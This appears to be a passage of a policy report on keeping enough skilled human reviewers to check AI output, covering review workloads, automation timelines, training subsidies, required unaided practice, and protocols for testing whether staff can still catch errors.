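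Universities could use their existing records to test whether computer science is losing its strongest applicants. They could compare the mathematics or programming scores of admitted students who later left the field with the scores of those who stayed, before and after 2022. These scores would not measure students' commitment to the field.

### More work to review

A profession that keeps all its experts can still become short of reviewers if AI produces more for them to check. According to figures that Singh and colleagues cite, AI wrote about three quarters of new code at Google in 2026, up from about half in late 2025, and engineers approved it. The amount of AI-written code would have risen by half if Google's total amount of new code stayed the same, or tripled if its engineers wrote as much themselves as before.

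*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers in which approved code changes rose by 98 percent and review time by 91 percent. If the 91 percent refers to all reviews combined, developers spent about as long reviewing each change as before. If it refers to the time per change, total review time nearly quadrupled. Companies did not deliver software any faster overall, which suggests that review had become a bottleneck.

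Cao gives examples from security and science. In 2025 only about 5 percent of the security reports sent to cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, described a real flaw, so its maintainers had to read about 20 reports to find one. About a fifth of all the reports were AI-generated, so AI was only part of the problem. Investigators also examined 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference, and found that at least 50 of them cited publications that did not exist. Three to five experts had reviewed each of these papers without noticing. They could have caught the false references by looking them up, so they probably lacked time or did not think to check.

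Suppose the amount of work that needs review grows by 10 percent a year (a rate chosen only for illustration). After ten years there is 2.6 times as much. If reviewers do not get faster, they can cover 39 percent of it if their number stays the same and 37 percent if their number has fallen by 3.5 percent. In a large profession, the growth of AI output would matter far more than a moderate fall in enrollment. Software that saved each reviewer about two minutes an hour would make up for the fall in the number of reviewers.

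Review work need not grow as fast as AI output, because people can rely on automatic tests or check a sample. But when reviewers cannot keep up, they may take shortcuts that let errors through. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and that an AI agent would follow its plan. Having more reviewers would reduce the pressure to take these shortcuts, though reviewers might still take them.

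### How soon AI might outperform the experts

Whether a fall in entrants matters depends on how long people will need human experts to judge AI. The table shows how a lasting 12 percent fall, starting in 2026, would affect three groups, assuming that one in thirty experts leaves each year and that a programmer needs five years of work after college to be able to review complex code.

| Who stops entering in 2026 | First smaller class qualifies | Shortfall in 2030 | Shortfall in 2040 | Shortfall in 2050 |
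|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical graduates choosing radiology | 2032 | none | 2.9 percent | 5.5 percent |
| College students who would review code | 2035 | none | 1.9 percent | 4.8 percent |
| College students who would become radiologists | 2040 | none | none | 3.5 percent |

As of late 2026, forecasts of when AI will outperform experts in most fields range from before 2030 to around 2050. If it happens by 2030 and people then trust AI to do the checking, students who avoid a field in 2026 will not weaken oversight, because they would not have qualified in time. Existing experts would have to oversee AI through the years when its output grows fastest, so it would matter much more whether they stayed in their jobs and kept their skills.

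If AI does not outperform experts until 2050, disinvestment in 2026 would be harmful. A college student who gave up on radiology could otherwise have checked AI's work for ten years by then, and one who gave up on programming for 15. If AI outperforms experts at an intermediate date, the harm depends on how long training takes. If this happened in 2038, the medical graduate would have had six useful years and the programmer three, but the college student who wanted to be a radiologist would still have been in training.

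Even if the shortest timelines for automation are right, a field will need some new entrants as long as people still want a few experts who can examine a case themselves.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 70 percent chance that AI will take over the checking by 2030 and a 30 percent chance that this will take until 2050. Training another reviewer costs the same in both cases but is useful only in the 2050 case, so it is worthwhile if the reviewer's work in that case would be worth more than 3.3 times the cost of training. That threshold is low for a field where one missed error could affect millions of people.

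The worst outcome is that people act on a forecast of fast AI progress and progress turns out to be slow. Suppose that from 2026 no students entered college to become radiologists, and by 2032 AI was clearly progressing slowly. Students who enrolled that year would qualify in 2046. By then, the six missing classes would have made the profession 18 percent smaller, compared with about 2 percent if only 12 percent of students in those classes had stayed away.

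## Measures to keep experts in supply

To prevent such a gap, a government first has to know its cause. Scholarships do little for graduates who cannot find a first job, and subsidizing first jobs does not help experienced doctors whose skills are fading from lack of practice. Hardly anyone has tested remedies in professions that AI is changing, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, aviation and economic models.

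### Persuading people to train

Students who look only at current pay will miss a shortage that is still years away. Nobody can predict when AI will outperform experts, but governments could publish how many people are training for each profession and how many of its members are close to retirement. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) suggests that companies disclose AI-linked changes in headcount and their spending on training, which would also show students where entry-level jobs are disappearing. Such figures cost little to publish but may have little effect, since the German workers who learned how automatable their jobs were did not look up courses any more often than others.

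Scholarships can help when training is worth more to society than to the student. In the earlier example of ten-year training, a scholarship slightly above $27,000 would cover the student's expected loss and so change their decision. But if nine of ten recipients would have enrolled anyway, the government spends about $270,000 for each additional expert. In a field like radiology, where the number of training places limits the number of new experts, scholarships may not produce any more of them.

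Well-paid careers in reviewing AI could attract students even without scholarships. Catalini and colleagues propose public funding for independent evaluators who test widely used AI systems and publish what they find. They also want companies to carry insurance or post financial guarantees against harm done by their AI agents, which would give them a reason to pay for checking. They concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks, and that insurers would first need standard reports of AI failures.

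The way employers pay reviewers can also affect how carefully they work. Translators who correct machine drafts, for example, earn more by checking faster. A client who wants careful work could plant errors in some texts and base part of the pay on how many the translator finds.

### Paying for the first job

Harker (2026) argues in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* that firms never hired beginners mainly for what they produced, since a partner often had to redo a first-year associate's document. If AI takes over the work that helped pay for training, someone else has to cover the cost.

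Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* proposes jobs whose main purpose is learning. Young lawyers would shadow negotiations, practice courtroom arguments and gradually lead cases, discussing their choices with a mentor. Firms that automate entry-level jobs, rather than taxpayers, would pay for white-collar training through a shared fund. The paper cites Britain's apprenticeship levy, a payroll charge that larger employers can recover only by spending it on approved training. A payroll levy would be easier to collect than a charge for automating jobs, because a new company that never hired beginners would have no automated jobs to declare.

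Medical residencies give an idea of what it costs to fund expert training. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, spent about $6.1 billion on direct payments for residency training in fiscal year 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Graduate Medical Education, 2025*. The money supported the equivalent of 116,431 full-time trainees, or about $52,000 each. The full cost is higher because other programs contribute. GAO, the federal audit office, counted more than $16.3 billion in federal and state spending on residencies in 2015. *Federal Support for Graduate Medical Education* estimates the cost for military trainees at $199,000 to $387,000 each.

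Hospitals trained more radiologists even as applications declined, which shows that funded places can protect a profession when interest falls. But residents also do work that hospitals need, and the law requires doctors for much of it. A law firm might have less use for trainees. Public funding can also be slow to expand. According to GAO, a recent batch of Medicare-funded positions is expected to cost $1.8 billion over nine years, and the government has to distribute the positions in at least five yearly rounds.

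*The Broken Job Ladder* (Zhang, 2026) uses an economic model to compare ways of paying for beginners' training. If a beginner costs a firm $60,000 a year and AI can do the same routine work for $1,000, training the beginner costs the firm the difference of $59,000. In the model, beginners would cover much of this by accepting low pay, because a shortage of senior staff raises the pay they can expect later, but the market fails when they cannot live on so little.

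Loans are the cheapest solution to this problem in Zhang's model, but a graduate who borrows to enter a profession still bears the risk that AI will end it. Subsidies to employers can also work if someone verifies that training takes place. If employers are paid only for hiring, a junior employee might spend the day copying AI output. A payment that comes only after the trainee qualifies has to be larger when managers care less about the future.

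Zhang favors residencies run by universities, which would charge firms for supervised work and charge graduates tuition. Luis Rayo, whose apprenticeship model is described above, also leans toward adapting education. He told Kellogg Insight (2026) that trainees could repay employers by working for lower pay after training, or governments could offer grants and loans, but that both options are costly.

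### Required practice without AI

An employer that makes its staff practice without AI bears the whole cost, while its rivals can hire the people it trained. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) compares expertise to a shared pasture that each herder has reason to overgraze. A professional association could avoid this problem by setting the same rule for every firm. Lovett's suggestions, offered as hypotheses, include minimum periods of unaided work and AI-free settings where beginners can practice.

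Some regulators already require recent practice, as Gan and Gan describe. An American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active license. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning, and all licensed operators take a yearly operating test. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

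Among 126 airline pilots, recent practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. But three landings may not exercise the skills most at risk, because pilots who rely on automation keep their physical control of the aircraft better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Regulators also need records to tell whether pilots are practicing. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include more manual flying, but three years later government auditors found that it was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did it.

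Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to calculate how much practice is enough. In their simulation, people who do 20 percent of tasks without AI keep 92 percent more ability than people with no such requirement. Ability grows through practice at a rate α and fades through reliance on AI at a rate β. If people do a share p of the tasks and AI does the rest, their equation implies that ability eventually settles at about

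1 − (β/α) × (1 − p)/p

of its maximum, or near zero if this number is negative. When the learning rate is ten times the forgetting rate, 20 percent practice preserves 60 percent of the maximum, and 10 percent practice preserves only 10 percent. When it is three times the forgetting rate, even 20 percent practice is too little. A single quota for every profession would therefore be arbitrary.

The rates are rough. For aviation, Park and colleagues took a 38 percent failure rate on a test to mean that pilots had lost 38 percent of their ability on average.

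Beginners need a different rule because they have no skill to preserve yet. In the high school trial described earlier, a chatbot that gave hints avoided the harm caused by one that gave answers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of competitive programmers, also recommends hints over answers, along with exams that prohibit AI. Such exams might only screen out people who had learned little, but students who know an exam is coming may practice differently.

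### Simulation

Simulated work could replace some of the practice that beginners used to get on the job. Catalini and colleagues want governments to fund "flight simulators for work" in areas such as cybersecurity, emergency response and infrastructure operations. Reactor operators already rehearse specified emergencies every year, using a simulator for those they could not safely practice on a working reactor. The medical training results mentioned at the start are also encouraging.

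For radiologists or translators, the simulator could be as simple as a collection of old scans with known diagnoses, or translations with planted errors. Much of the cost would be paying experts to choose cases and explain mistakes. They would have to keep adding cases, because a collection from 2026 would not contain the errors that AI makes in 2030. Bainbridge's objection about unforeseen faults still applies.

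### Public money for rare languages

A small language program may not survive on tuition even if the government needs every graduate. The United States has long paid for teaching in languages it considers critical to national security, but it is hard to tell from enrollment figures how much the money achieved.

The Modern Language Association counted about 10,600 enrollments in Arabic at American colleges in 2002, 24,000 in 2006 and 35,000 in 2009. In January 2006, President George W. Bush announced the National Security Language Initiative, which expanded funding for Arabic and other critical languages. That was too late for its funding to explain much of the first increase, which followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. By 2021, enrollment had fallen to about 22,900, even though federal language programs continued.

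These totals include many beginners who will never be able to review a translation. To keep a supply of reviewers, a government could fund teachers directly, regardless of enrollment. In the earlier example of 40 Korean specialists, five taught at the only program. If each cost $150,000 a year, the government could keep all five for $750,000 a year and avoid rebuilding the program later.

### Testing whether people can still check

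Gan and Gan propose a protocol to determine whether an organization's staff could take over if its automated checker failed. It has five main steps:

1. The organization names an error that people must be able to catch without the checker, and lists the information they would still have.
2. It decides what share of these errors they must catch, and how much correct work they may wrongly flag.
3. It tests staff on new cases, with and without the checker. It also tests the checker alone and people without the specialized training.
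4. It repeats the tests and records everyone's practice and training, to estimate how fast skill fades and what restores it.
5. It measures how long new reviewers take to become useful, then calculates how much skill it must have when the checker fails.

The tests produce a standard measure of how well people tell errors from correct work:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct work flagged)

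Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Skill is the square of d′ without the checker, minus the same figure for people without the training. In Gan and Gan's illustration, staff who catch 50 percent of errors and flag 5 percent of correct work have a skill of 2.46. To catch 90 percent of errors while still flagging 5 percent of correct work, they would need a skill of 8.31. The organization would have to start at 11.4 to stay above 8.31 until new training helped, given the rate of skill loss and the training delay in Gan and Gan's earlier calculation. Letting staff flag 20 percent of correct work would lower the required skill from 8.31 to 4.26.

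The protocol doesn't set a fixed amount of unaided practice, so the organization has to find out how much it needs to meet its own target. Gan and Gan suggest borrowing from the reactor rules by requiring a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests, and supervision for anyone who falls short. They do not prohibit automation. If staff could not meet the target, the organization could delay decisions, suspend the service or use a second checker, and might then need few or no human reviewers.

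In the illustration, guaranteeing that people can catch at least half the errors adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15 percent with the best one. A real organization would also have to pay for large tests. A test with 100 faulty and 100 correct cases could distinguish a team that catches 50 percent of errors from one that catches 90 percent, but it could not detect the skill lost in a single period. The protocol is still a proposal and needs a long-term trial.

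Margondai and colleagues want regulators to set performance targets, such as how many errors a person and an AI system must catch together. A rule that only requires a human to be involved does not ensure that the human can do the job.

### Deciding which jobs to automate

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) offers a protocol for identifying jobs that should not be fully automated. The expected net benefit of automating a job must first be at least 15 percent. The organization then scores four risks from 0 to 1: losing knowledge that is hard to write down, becoming less able to recover from failures, having to restore human oversight because of regulation, and losing trust. A score of 0.70 or more on any of them rules out full automation.

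If the knowledge or recovery risk is too high, a person keeps the job. If the regulatory risk is too high, AI does the work under human supervision, and if the trust risk is too high, AI assists while a person decides. A job that passes every test still gets human supervision if its weighted average risk is 0.60 or more. The table shows four examples.

| Job | Deciding score | Result |
|---|---|---|
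| Entering invoices | Average risk, 0.10 | Automate |
| Responding to software failures | Recovery risk, 0.82 | Keep the person |
| Coaching managers | Trust risk, 0.83 | AI assists, a person decides |
| Reviewing major system designs | Knowledge risk, 0.80 | Keep the person |

The two protocols could lead to different decisions about the same job, such as responding to software failures. Under Gan and Gan's protocol, an organization might automate the job if its staff passed the tests and kept practicing. Under the other, it would keep a person in the job but would not test whether that person could still find the fault.

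*When Not to Automate* scores each job by what would be lost if that job disappeared, but none of its scores covers how the job prepares people for other jobs. This is a weakness because an organization could keep its senior reviewers and automate the routine work through which their successors would have learned. The paper adds a warning for processes in which automated tasks take up at least 80 percent of the time, but the warning does not measure lost training, and it does not apply if regulation requires a person at any step.

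The weights came from discussions among researchers at Santander AI Lab, and the four examples are simplified profiles. A comparison with past automation decisions is under way but has no results yet.

### The case against subsidies

Subsidies may train people for work that disappears. At Medicare's rate of $52,000 a year, five years of training would cost about $262,000 per reviewer. Given the 30 percent chance of slow AI progress assumed earlier, a reviewer's work would have to be worth about $870,000 if progress is slow to justify that cost. This objection assumes that AI will soon check work reliably and that the training has little other use. It is weaker for short training, and a government can limit its losses by funding one class at a time.

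Others expect shortages to correct themselves as rising pay draws people back. This works only if schools and teachers are still there, beginners can afford to train, and the public can wait for them to finish. Pay must also reflect the harm reviewers prevent.

Another reason to hesitate over subsidies is that high interest rates may have caused much of the decline in hiring. Harker notes that job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March 2022, when the Federal Reserve began raising rates, eight months before ChatGPT's release. If they did, hiring could recover without help, and firms would collect subsidies for beginners they would have hired anyway. But Harker also acknowledges the reply from Brynjolfsson and colleagues that the employment gap for young workers kept widening after rates came down.

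Money might also do more good if it paid for tools that let each expert check more. Catalini and colleagues want governments to fund shared testing tools and public records of AI failures. A tool that let 1,000 reviewers do twice as much would avoid the need to train another 1,000, which would cost $262 million at the rate above. This assumes the tool doesn't miss the same errors as the AI it checks and its users stay skilled enough to notice when it fails. Gan and Gan's model suggests that better tools would give employers less reason to keep those users in practice. The argument for tools is strongest in large fields such as programming, because doubling each expert's output doesn't help in a language with no qualified reviewers left.
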